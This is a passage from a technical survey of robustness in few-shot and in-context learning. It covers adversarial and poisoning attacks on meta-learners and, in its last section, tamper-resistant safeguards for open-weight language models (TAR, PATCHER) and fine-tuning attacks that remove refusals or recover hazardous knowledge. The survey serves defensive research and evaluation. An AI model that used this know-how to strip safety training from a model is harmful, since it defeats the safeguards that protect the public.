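AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is a stricter standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning with two other kinds of attack, one of which, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, and the settings are the same for every defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. Goldblum and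 colleagues didn't run it, so their results don't show how much further AQ's accuracy would fall.

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples*, used AutoAttack to test a defence that needs neither meta-learning nor attacked training images. They train a network to recognize images after a filter has removed fine detail, on the theory that attacks mostly alter that detail. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, they report 79.8% clean accuracy and 75.9% under PGD, about 31 points above the best AQ result, which they copied from the original AQ paper.

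These results warrant caution because accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (77.1%) than under PGD, even though AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and counts the worst result for each image. PGD also lowered accuracy on mini-ImageNet by only half a point, from 66.3% to 65.8%. One possible explanation is that the attacks targeted the network without fully accounting for the filtering. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the alterations in the coarse detail that passes through it. Evaluation guidelines therefore recommend *adaptive attacks*, designed for the specific defence, in addition to a fixed set such as AutoAttack.

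Unlike AQ, the method also adapts to the unlabelled query images before classifying them. Without this adaptation, its accuracy under PGD fell from 75.9% to 61.8%. Even the lower figure would be remarkable if it held under an adaptive attack.

A proof of robustness does not depend on the choice of attack. Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced PGD training with interval bound propagation, which uses the range of allowed pixel values to calculate the range of possible outputs. If the correct class scores highest throughout that output range, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS, their calibrated classifier had 37.7% clean accuracy, 28.1% accuracy under PGD and 23.3% provably robust accuracy. The last figure is only about three points above the accuracy of always predicting the same class.

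### Attacks outside the trained limit

Even a proof of robustness covers only the alterations it was written for, here up to 8/255 per pixel value. A mini-ImageNet image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 values, so changing them all by 8/255 produces an alteration with a Euclidean length of about 4.6. An attacker limited only by that length could instead change 100 pixels, altering each of their values by about 67/255. The total alteration would be the same length, but the change to each value would be far larger than any the learner saw in training.

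Goldblum and colleagues ran one test in which perturbations could exceed ε, the limit used in training. They used DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Against two steps of this attack, AQ with R2D2 had 14.5% accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, which was better than the transfer baseline's 0.4% but worse than always giving the same answer.

Wang and colleagues (2021) trained learners against perturbations of ε = 2/255, then tested them against the same type of perturbation at sizes up to 10/255. Robust MAML remained much more accurate than ordinary MAML, but its accuracy fell steadily as ε grew. Some robustness therefore carries over to larger perturbations, but there is no threshold below which the learner is safe.

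Practice tasks that each contain a different attack could prepare a learner for unknown ones. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses meta-learning to look for features that stay the same across several known attacks. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) applies MAML to radio signal classification, with practice tasks built from a range of attacks. When a new attack appears, the model adapts to a few examples of it. Someone must first notice the attack and collect labelled examples, which gives the attacker a reason to keep changing methods. AQ, by contrast, is meant to withstand the first attacked image it sees.

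### Poisoned support sets

AQ assumes that the support images are clean. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*. Their attack makes small changes to support images so that the learner adapts badly and misclassifies unaltered queries. Like meta-training, the attack differentiates through the adaptation, but it uses the gradients to change the support images and raise the query loss.

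In a small support set, a single poisoned image can shift a ProtoNet prototype much as a single wrong label does.

The attack was very effective when the attacker had full access to the learner. Oldewage and colleagues used Meta-Dataset to test it on Simple CNAPs, a relative of ProtoNet that also adjusts its features to each task. Altering 20% of the examples in each class greatly reduced accuracy, including on queries not used to design the attack. In some settings, the learner did worse than random guessing.

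The coordinated attack worked much less well on a learner it had not been designed for. Even when the second learner had the same type of network and similar training data, the effect shrank markedly when only half of the support set was poisoned. In that case, the attack did no better than a much simpler one, which alters images individually to fool the adapted classifier and puts them in the support set. Keeping the model secret may therefore give some protection against this attack, but not against someone who can obtain the model or a close copy.

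Yin and colleagues had tested a version of the simpler attack on ADML. With single-step alterations to every support image, MAML's accuracy on clean queries fell from 61.5% to 41.5%, while ADML's fell from 59.4% to 58.1%. This is encouraging, but the same weak attack had made ADML look robust to altered queries. AQ might also offer some protection, since the same network processes query and support images, and training discourages its features from changing under small alterations. However, AQ does not train the network on coordinated changes to the support set.

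*FCert* (2024) aims to guarantee that few-shot classifiers built on large pretrained models withstand poisoning. It assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can replace the images and labels of a fixed number of support examples with anything. The guarantee therefore covers both wrong labels and altered images, but it can hold only if enough of the support examples are genuine.

### Large vision models

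Recent work on robust few-shot learning often starts from CLIP and does not use practice tasks. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and learns a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, from a few attacked examples of the new task. Earlier methods of this kind needed a large general data set, such as all of ImageNet. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines adversarial training with LoRA fine-tuning.

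Like the approach that failed for MAML, these methods train against attacks on the new task's own examples, but they start from much better features and sometimes have far more examples. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled images, while using 16 examples of each ImageNet class gives 16,000.

*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trains two sets of prompts, with a penalty that keeps them different, to separate useful features from shortcuts. After tuning on 16 images of each ImageNet class, the model was tested on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches. It averaged 23.9% accuracy on clean images and 7.8% on attacked ones. This was the best average among the methods compared and well above chance, but the attack still removed about two thirds of the accuracy that remained after the domain shift.

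## In-context learners trained on synthetic tasks

Few-shot learners that train on photographs have a limited stock of practice tasks. A program that generates artificial data sets can supply millions, and its designer can build drift, label noise or attacks into them. An in-context learner trained this way reads a new task's labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the missing labels in a single forward pass. (In-context risk minimization, by contrast, reads unlabelled inputs from real domains.)

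### Why low log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, called such a model a prior-data fitted network (PFN). Training repeats three steps.

1. Draw a task from the generator, such as a random function, and draw a data set from that task.
2. Give the transformer some of the examples with their labels (the support set D) and the other inputs without labels (the query set).
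3. Change the parameters to lower the log loss, −ln q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that the network gives to the label y of query x.

To see what this loss rewards, hold D and x fixed. Many of the generator's tasks could have produced D. Suppose that, across all of them, the query's label is 1 with probability p. A network that outputs q then has an average loss of

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

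which is lowest at q = p. This p is the Bayesian prediction. It averages over every task the generator can produce, and each task counts according to how common it is and how well it explains D. The network never computes these weights explicitly. It approaches p because any other output has a higher loss on average.

Müller and colleagues prove more generally that the average loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the Bayesian prediction and the network's. The two predictions match exactly only if the network can represent the Bayesian prediction and training finds the minimum loss. For one family of random smooth functions, where the Bayesian prediction has an exact formula, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For a harder version without a formula,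 the network came closer to the Bayesian prediction than two standard approximations did, and it predicted more than 200 times faster than either, excluding training time.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the approximation gets harder with higher-dimensional data and a generator that mixes more kinds of task. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predictions to whole posterior distributions. On real data sets, the method's samples were similar in quality to those of established methods.

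All of this concerns data that the generator could have produced. The theory gives no assurance about other data.

### A noise rate that training left out

An example with label noise shows what happens when the generator is wrong. Suppose the true label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the generator flips each support label with probability 0.2 but leaves query labels correct. A support set contains the same input five times, labelled 1 four times and 0 once.

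- If the true label is 1, these five labels have probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192.
- If it is 0, they have probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128.

The Bayesian prediction for label 1 is therefore 0.08192/0.0832 = 64/65, or 0.985. If the real flip rate is 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.77, so a learner trained at 0.2 is overconfident. Log loss would reveal this, but accuracy would not, because both predictions favour label 1. With a real flip rate of 0.4, predicting 0.985 has an expected log loss of 0.97, compared with 0.54 for predicting 0.77 and 0.69 for predicting 0.5.

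If the generator also flipped the query labels with probability 0.2, the learner would be predicting the noisy label, and its best answer would fall to 0.79. Training it to predict the true label requires clean query labels, as in the earlier remedy for noisy support sets.

A broader generator could use a flip rate of 0.2 in half of its tasks and 0.4 in the other half. The best answer is then 0.89, which is too cautious if the rate is 0.2 and too confident if it is 0.4. With more data, the learner can infer the rate, because two labels for the same input disagree 32% of the time at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one. Even if only 1% of practice tasks had the higher rate, about 83 pairs of labels from a task with that rate would typically be enough to make the two rates equally probable. But if no practice task had it, the Bayesian prediction would still be based on a rate of 0.2, no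 matter how much data contradicted it.

Some evidence suggests that noise in the synthetic training tasks changes what a transformer learns. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work on linear transformers, which omit the softmax step of ordinary attention. In that work, a one-layer linear transformer learns to take one step of gradient descent on the examples when it is trained on noiseless regression tasks, while linear transformers trained on tasks with different amounts of noise learn other iterative methods. *Transformers Can Perform Distributionally-robust Optimisation through In-context Learning* reports that transformers can learn a range of functions in context despite several types of perturbation, if they train on appropriate tasks.

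### Drift over time

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr et al., 2024) is the best-documented attempt to build a real difficulty into a generator, in this case tabular data that change over time. It builds on TabPFN, a PFN for small tables. TabPFN's generator draws random causal models, in which each variable depends on a few others through random weights plus noise, then picks some variables as inputs and one as the label. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* makes these causal models change over time.

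1. Draw a random causal model and a series of time periods.
2. Choose a small share of its causal links to drift.
3. Draw a second random network that takes the time as input and outputs the change in each drifting link.
4. Generate rows for each period with the weights for that period.
5. Train the transformer to predict labels in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones.

The inputs, the label and the drifting links are at random places in the causal model, so the drift may change how often different inputs occur, how often different labels occur, or how inputs and labels are related. The second network can also make several links change together.

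Suppose a hospital's cut-off for a diagnosis was 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four successive years. For the fifth year, pooling all the data would give a prediction of about 13, and using only the last year would give 16. A learner trained on tasks with steady drift can predict 18. But if the hospital returned to 10, 18 would be the least accurate of the three predictions.

Helli and colleagues evaluated the method on eight synthetic and ten real data sets, training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. The baselines, which included plain TabPFN and the decision-tree methods CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM, could use the time period as an input. The table gives results on the later periods. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

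| Data | Measure | Strongest baseline | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy (%) | 66.5 | 75.4 |
| Synthetic | AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Synthetic | Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real | Accuracy (%) | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| Real | AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real | Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The improvement is large on synthetic data but modest on real data, where the ranking of examples barely changed, so the better accuracy and calibration there may come mostly from more suitable probabilities. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement on real data partly to weaker drift than in the synthetic sets and partly to shifts that are more complex and harder to extrapolate. They also acknowledge that causal models with a few drifting links may not describe every real data set.

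The comparison with plain TabPFN is unusually informative because both versions trained on 30.72 million generated data sets and went through the same tuning. Helli and colleagues found that their encoding of time added little, so most of the benefit comes from the drift in the generator. The drift may slightly lower performance on real data from the training periods, where the drift version scored 81.4% and plain TabPFN 82.2%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Those intervals cover only differences between training runs, so they don't show how much the gain varies across real data sets.

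Helli and colleagues cite Wild-Time, a benchmark of natural change over time on which none of 13 methods consistently beat empirical risk minimization (ERM), so even a modest gain is notable. Their learner takes only about 11 seconds per data set for training and prediction combined, but it can't handle large tables because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows.

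### Poisoned examples

An attacker who controls part of the support set can do much more damage than random noise. Anwar and colleagues studied this with regression tasks in which each input has 20 random features and the label is an exact weighted sum of them. The learner sees 40 labelled examples, and the attacker replaces some of them to make the learner predict a chosen value for the query.

For the one-layer linear transformer, they prove that replacing a single example is enough to produce any prediction. The reason is visible in the formula for its prediction, which is, up to a constant factor,

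(1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query),

where N is the number of examples. Take the factor as 1 and N as 40. If the 39 genuine examples contribute 2 and the attacker wants 10, the replacement has to contribute 8, so its label times its dot product with the query must be 320. With a dot product of 4, a label of 80 does it.

Labels in these tasks have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a method that discarded outliers would ignore a label of 80. One step of gradient descent does not discard outliers, and neither does ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model. Unlike the image attacks described earlier, this attack has no limit ε on the size of the change.

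Anwar and colleagues then attacked transformers with the same architecture as the language model GPT-2 but trained on the regression tasks. Changing the features of one example was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while changing only labels generally took several examples. Deeper models were not consistently more robust. Longer contexts helped when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion of altered examples was fixed.

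The Bayesian account suggests that these models fail because the generator never produced a corrupted example, so training did not favour any particular response to corruption. Two networks that make the same predictions on ordinary data can therefore differ on attacked data. Anwar and colleagues found this with larger transformers, where an attack designed for one often failed to steer another that differed only in its random starting weights.

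Including the attack in the training tasks helped considerably. At each training step, the researchers used five gradient steps to construct altered examples and trained the model to still predict the correct value.

- *More altered examples.* Training with three altered examples gave significant robustness when the attacker altered seven, especially in models trained on altered features.
- *A different kind of alteration.* Training on altered labels gave only modest protection against altered features, and the reverse was also true.
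- *Cost.* Training on altered features barely reduced accuracy on clean data, while training on altered labels reduced it moderately.
- *Timing.* Adding attacks for 100,000 steps after 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as using them for 500,000 steps from the start.

The first result shows carry-over, although seven altered examples are only 17.5% of the support set, and the second shows its limit. The test attacks came from a gradient search similar to the one used in training, so a different search might find more damaging alterations. Anwar and colleagues also urge caution because linear regression is so simple.

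Related work applies the idea to in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer chooses actions from a record of earlier actions and rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer to find the best actions despite a population of attackers, trained alongside it, that falsify the rewards. It reports that the transformer clearly outperformed standard algorithms for bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown rewards), including some designed for contaminated rewards.

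### Attacked queries

An attacker may instead leave the support set unchanged and alter the query. Adversarial querying prepared few-shot image classifiers for this by adapting them to clean support images and training them on attacked queries. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analysed the same setup for one-layer linear transformers. It concluded that a model trained on attacked queries from many tasks can be robust on new tasks when given only clean examples. It also reported that such models lose some accuracy on clean inputs and need many examples.

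Their guarantee concerns the average margin, where the margin is how far the score falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. The average margin doesn't determine accuracy, since a margin of 10 on half the queries and −1 on the rest averages 4.5, yet half the answers are wrong. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) replaced the margin guarantee with one about errors and allowed more than one layer.

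In this newer analysis, each task has two classes with bell-shaped distributions centred at opposite points. All tasks share the same class means and variances, but a random rotation turns the whole picture differently in each. An attacker can move a query by a limited distance in any direction. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently, the most robust classifier gives feature i the weight

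μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ),

where μᵢ is the feature's mean for the positive class, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is a number that grows with the size of the attack. With no attack, τ is 0 and the classifier relies heavily on features with little variance. A larger τ evens out the weights.

Suppose the means are 2 and 1, the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the attacker can move a query by about 0.89. The formula then gives τ = 1.

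| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (τ = 0) | 0.5 and 4 | 98.7 | 73.4 |
| Best under attack (τ = 1) | 0.4 and 0.8 | 96.3 | 81.4 |

As in the earlier example of a fragile feature, the clean support examples don't show which classifier is needed, so the model has to learn this during training.

Kumano proves, under several conditions, that after adversarial pretraining on T tasks with N examples each, the transformer's error under attack exceeds the lowest achievable error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T + 1/N. Ordinary pretraining leaves a gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in special cases such as equal variances, where both classifiers in the table would have the same boundary.

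- The attack must be too small to cancel the difference between the classes.
- The number of layers must be at least the number of distinct variances among the features that help tell the classes apart. This is sufficient but not always necessary, and in a simulation with ten variances, two layers came close to the best possible error.
- Training must find the best parameters within a bound on their size. Kumano proves that gradient-based training succeeds only for a two-layer model with at most two distinct variances, when a single matrix is trained.
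- New tasks must share the means and variances of the practice tasks.

The last condition limits "unseen" to a new rotation of a familiar problem, with an attack no larger than in training. The result also confirms that robustness can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data and can require more examples. To reach the same excess error that ordinary prediction reaches with one example, robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to the square root of the number of features.

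Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes that did not appear in training. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Data and pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 77.4 | 27.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256, ordinary | 78.0 | 23.8 |
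| Caltech-256, adversarial | 74.6 | 62.4 |

On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining nearly doubled robust accuracy, but only to about the level of guessing, and clean accuracy fell by ten points. On Caltech-256, the gain in robust accuracy was larger and the loss of clean accuracy was smaller. These tests go beyond the theory's assumptions because they use real images, but Kumano notes that the approach's value at the scale of current foundation models is unknown.

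### How much a broader generator can do

One response to all these limits is to include more kinds of variation in the generator. The Bayesian argument supports this, because a learner can infer the noise rate or drift of a new data set only if training included something like it. So does the drift experiment, where changing the generator accounted for most of the improvement. In reinforcement learning, *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* reports that adding adversarial variations of the training environments improved both robustness and generalization, and attributes the better generalization to the greater variety of tasks.

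Training on a broader mixture of tasks has drawbacks. In the noise example, the mixed generator lowered the best prediction from 0.985 to 0.89 even when the old noise rate of 0.2 was correct, and only more data could make up the difference. A broader mixture also makes the Bayesian prediction harder for a network to approximate.

The more serious objection is that variety of one kind may not help with another. Training on a million random rotations does not prepare a model for new variances, and training on altered labels helped only a little against altered features. More training on a narrow generator can even do harm. The transformer that Rufolo and colleagues trained on white-noise signals got worse on random binary signals as training went on. The number of generated data sets is therefore a poor measure of breadth. The generator needs to vary the property that will differ in use, and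 its designer may not know which property that is.

### Learned optimizers on unfamiliar problems

Learned optimizers raise the same problem outside prediction. An optimizer searches for the lowest value of a function, and an outer loop can train one on many practice functions. *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, September 2026) cites a comparison by Ma and colleagues in which learned methods failed on test suites unlike those used in training, while classical algorithms remained robust. It also cites a system that learned to select an algorithm on one suite but did not transfer to another, which its developers attributed to the low similarity between the suites.

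Learned optimizers sometimes work on new problems. *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026) tested learned policies for steering a solver on problems of the same classes as in training but 5 to 10 times larger. The policies solved every problem and were between 1.76 and 12.5 times faster than the best-tuned ordinary version. *Meta-Black-Box Optimization Can Do Search Guidance for Expensive Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) used a harder test, with unseen types of problem and more variables, and its learned method still generally beat the baselines.

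Van der Schelling and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting what the outer loop learns. Their policy chooses which of four established optimizers to run next, and for how long, rather than inventing its own search steps. After training on 100 problems, it beat all four optimizers on 100 held-out problems at all but the smallest budgets. It also beat all four on one unfamiliar suite. On two others it only matched a random schedule over the same optimizers, although both approaches did much better than random search and came close to the best single optimizer. The researchers call this robustness under distribution shift, but on those two suites the robustness seems to come from the four optimizers, since choosing among them at random worked just as well.

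*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found a similar pattern in one experiment, where algorithms proposed by a language model did significantly worse than the other learned algorithms on familiar tasks but best on unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes this to the proposals staying close to PPO, the widely used method they started from.

A user of TabPFN could add a similar safeguard by holding back some labelled rows and checking whether a conventional method, such as CatBoost, predicts them better. This would catch many mismatches between the generator and the data. It would work less well for drift, because every labelled row comes from the past and the mismatch may begin later.

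## Language-model safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can monitor requests and refuse some users. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can run a copy. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, access controls and filters on inputs and outputs then stop working. The remaining safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, are in the weights, which anyone with a copy can change by fine-tuning. Earlier work found that a few fine-tuning steps could remove ordinary refusal training.

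*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that uses meta-learning to make safeguards harder to remove.

### Meta-learning with the goal reversed

MAML looks for starting parameters from which a few training steps work well. TAR looks for starting parameters from which a particular kind of training fails. The inner loop is the adversary's fine-tuning, and the outer loop keeps the model safe after it. The objective is to minimize, over the released parameters θ,

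λ₁ × (average over attacks of the safety loss at attack(θ)) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary tasks at θ).

The second term preserves the model's general abilities, since most people will use the model as released. Without this term, a model that had forgotten everything would satisfy the safety objective.

A one-parameter example shows why the reversed problem is hard. Suppose the harmful loss is ½(θ − 2)² and the attacker takes gradient steps of size 0.1, so each step removes 10% of the distance to 2. A model released 10 units from 2 is only 0.012 units away after 64 steps. It would have to start about 850 units away to remain one unit away after 64 steps, and about 720,000 units away to do so after 128. Moving the model further from harmful behaviour is therefore a poor defence. The outer loop needs to find a region where the harmful loss is high and almost flat, so that the attacker's gradient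 steps make little progress. A large network might have such a region, although this quadratic loss does not.

### How TAR trains a model

1. Start with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, TAR first trains the network to turn hazardous text into random internal features. To protect refusals, it starts from a model that already refuses.
2. Simulate a 64-step fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, drawn from a small set of attacks with different data and learning rates.
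3. Compute the safety loss at several points along this run, using text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
4. Compute the ordinary loss at θ. This is the prediction error on harmless text, plus a penalty for changing the model's internal features on that text.
5. Discard the attacked copy, update θ to lower the weighted sum of the two losses, and return to step 2.

Differentiating through 64 updates of a model with eight billion parameters would take far too much memory. TAR instead writes the attacked parameters as θ + δ and treats the displacement δ as a constant, so it can apply the gradient at θ + δ to θ. This *straight-through* approximation is closely related to first-order MAML. In the one-parameter example, moving θ by one unit moves the result of 64 steps by only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.001 units, but the approximation treats this as a full unit. The gradient still has the right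 direction in that example, but it may not with many parameters.

The choice of safety loss mattered a lot. An earlier method, MLAC, maximized the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but it soon fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead maximized the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every next word fragment is equally likely. Because entropy has an upper limit, an explosion at the start could not improve the outer loop's objective, and training eventually kept entropy high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, the safety loss rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

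### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two domains, mostly of 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Best rival" is the lowest average among the four other safeguards, and "ordinary knowledge" is accuracy on unrelated exam questions before any attack.

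| Domain | Hazardous, no safeguard | Hazardous, best rival after attacks | Hazardous, TAR after attacks | Ordinary, no safeguard | Ordinary, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR is far ahead of the other methods. Nearly all of its resistance comes from the meta-training, since accuracy on the biosecurity questions recovered to 61.6% with the initial safeguard alone. TAR also lowers accuracy on ordinary knowledge by 10.6 points on average, compared with about two points or less for the best rival method. Giving the safety loss a smaller weight reduced this drop in the biosecurity model from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised accuracy on the hazardous questions after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

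Where TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was low too, so the attack had partly damaged the model. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But an innocent user whose data included hazardous text could damage a model in the same way. Fine-tuning on clean data did not cause this damage. When the biosecurity model was fine-tuned on economics, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose by only two points.

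The results for refusals were much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before the attacks, TAR complied more often than the ordinary model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. TAR training also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Retesting within the original limits

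TAR was first released with a claim that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the released biosecurity models against the kind of attacks TAR was supposed to withstand.

- Repeating the original tests gave widely varying results, and the worst run of each restored accuracy to over 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.
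- Modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up recovered most of the restricted knowledge more reliably.
- The standard benchmark procedure had understated how much hazardous knowledge the first released model still had.
- A revised model fixed that problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

They conclude that the knowledge was probably still in the model, and that "unlearning" is a misleading name for what the safeguard did.

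They also object to averaging results over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first release, 20 used the same method and data with different settings, while the most effective kind accounted for only two. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be only 28%, even though an attacker needs just one of the two that worked. The same difference between average and worst-case loss motivated TR-MAML and DR-MAML.

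Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which is the source of the figures above. They traced the first model's hidden knowledge to hazardous text that had slipped into the supposedly harmless training data, and retrained the models without it. They also found a bug that made the test attacks read their data in orders already used in training. After fixing it, they confirmed that results vary at 1,000 steps, but reported consistent resistance at 500 steps against nearly all their attacks. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands. Training simulated only 64 steps, so some robustness did carry over to longer attacks.

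### Options that training left out

In one of TAR's own experiments, robustness depended heavily on which attacks the inner loop simulated. A type of fine-tuning that had broken earlier versions of the method restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when training left it out. When training included a short version of this attack, accuracy after the full attack was 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. This is true before release, but developers can't patch copies that other people already hold.

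Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that methods requiring no training could get harmful answers from models protected by TAR or by SEAM, a defence described below. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. Tamirisa and colleagues had explicitly limited their claims to fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models with only 4 to 16 simulated steps, so they did not test TAR at its strongest. The results still show that resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough to keep a released model safe, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues. Adding one of the new attacks to training reduced attack success rates by 10% to 20%, but most of the problem remained.

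Two premises of the argument for training on simulated problems fail here: the first, that the simulated attacks resemble the real ones, and the third, that the robustness learned from them carries over. Simulating some of the attacker's options may make those attacks take more time or resources, but it gives little reason for confidence about the others. Qi and colleagues compare a reasonable claim about a safeguard to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with a stated set of tools for 15 minutes.

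### Longer attacks, simulated and real

The attacker also decides how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 defences and tested six of them on four models, continuing the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though sometimes by as little as 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

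The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr throughout. However, Zephyr's accuracy on ordinary questions was only 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% without the defence. The study did not test TAR. Two of the six defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate an attack during training, but only a single harmful step, so their results are weak evidence of what a 64-step inner loop would achieve.

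Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks (inner loops) of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones protected the model for longer. But longer attacks take more compute, because TAR simulates a new attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which keeps TAR's basic objective but uses each simulated attack many times.

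1. Run a long simulated attack from θ and record the total displacement δ.
2. For the next k updates, keep δ fixed and train θ to give safe answers both at θ and at θ + δ.
3. Compute a new δ from the updated θ, and repeat.

For example, if an attack takes 500 steps and PATCHER uses it for 100 updates, each update requires an average of five attack steps instead of 500.

The paper also bounds the relative error in the outer gradient. For a small learning rate η, the main part of the bound is

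η [M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)],

where T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Lengthening the simulated attack until it matches the real one removes the second term. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack, because PATCHER, like TAR, ignores how the attack itself changes when θ changes. Reusing δ adds only a term proportional to η². All this assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, so the analysis covers longer attacks but not different ones.

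The experiments did vary the fine-tuning data, using three sets of harmful data. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on each set, averaged over three benchmarks. SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | First data set | Second data set | Third data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.1 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Booster | 54.9 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
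| TAR | 88.1 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| PATCHER | 20.9 | 34.6 | 48.1 |

PATCHER performs best in every column, but its advantage over SFT shrinks from 30 points to 9. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the first data set. Booster and TAR both do worse than SFT, much as many meta-learners for domain shift failed to beat ERM. TAR's poor result deserves some caution, because PATCHER's developers ran TAR themselves on a much smaller model, and refusal was always TAR's weaker application.

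### Defences without a simulated attack

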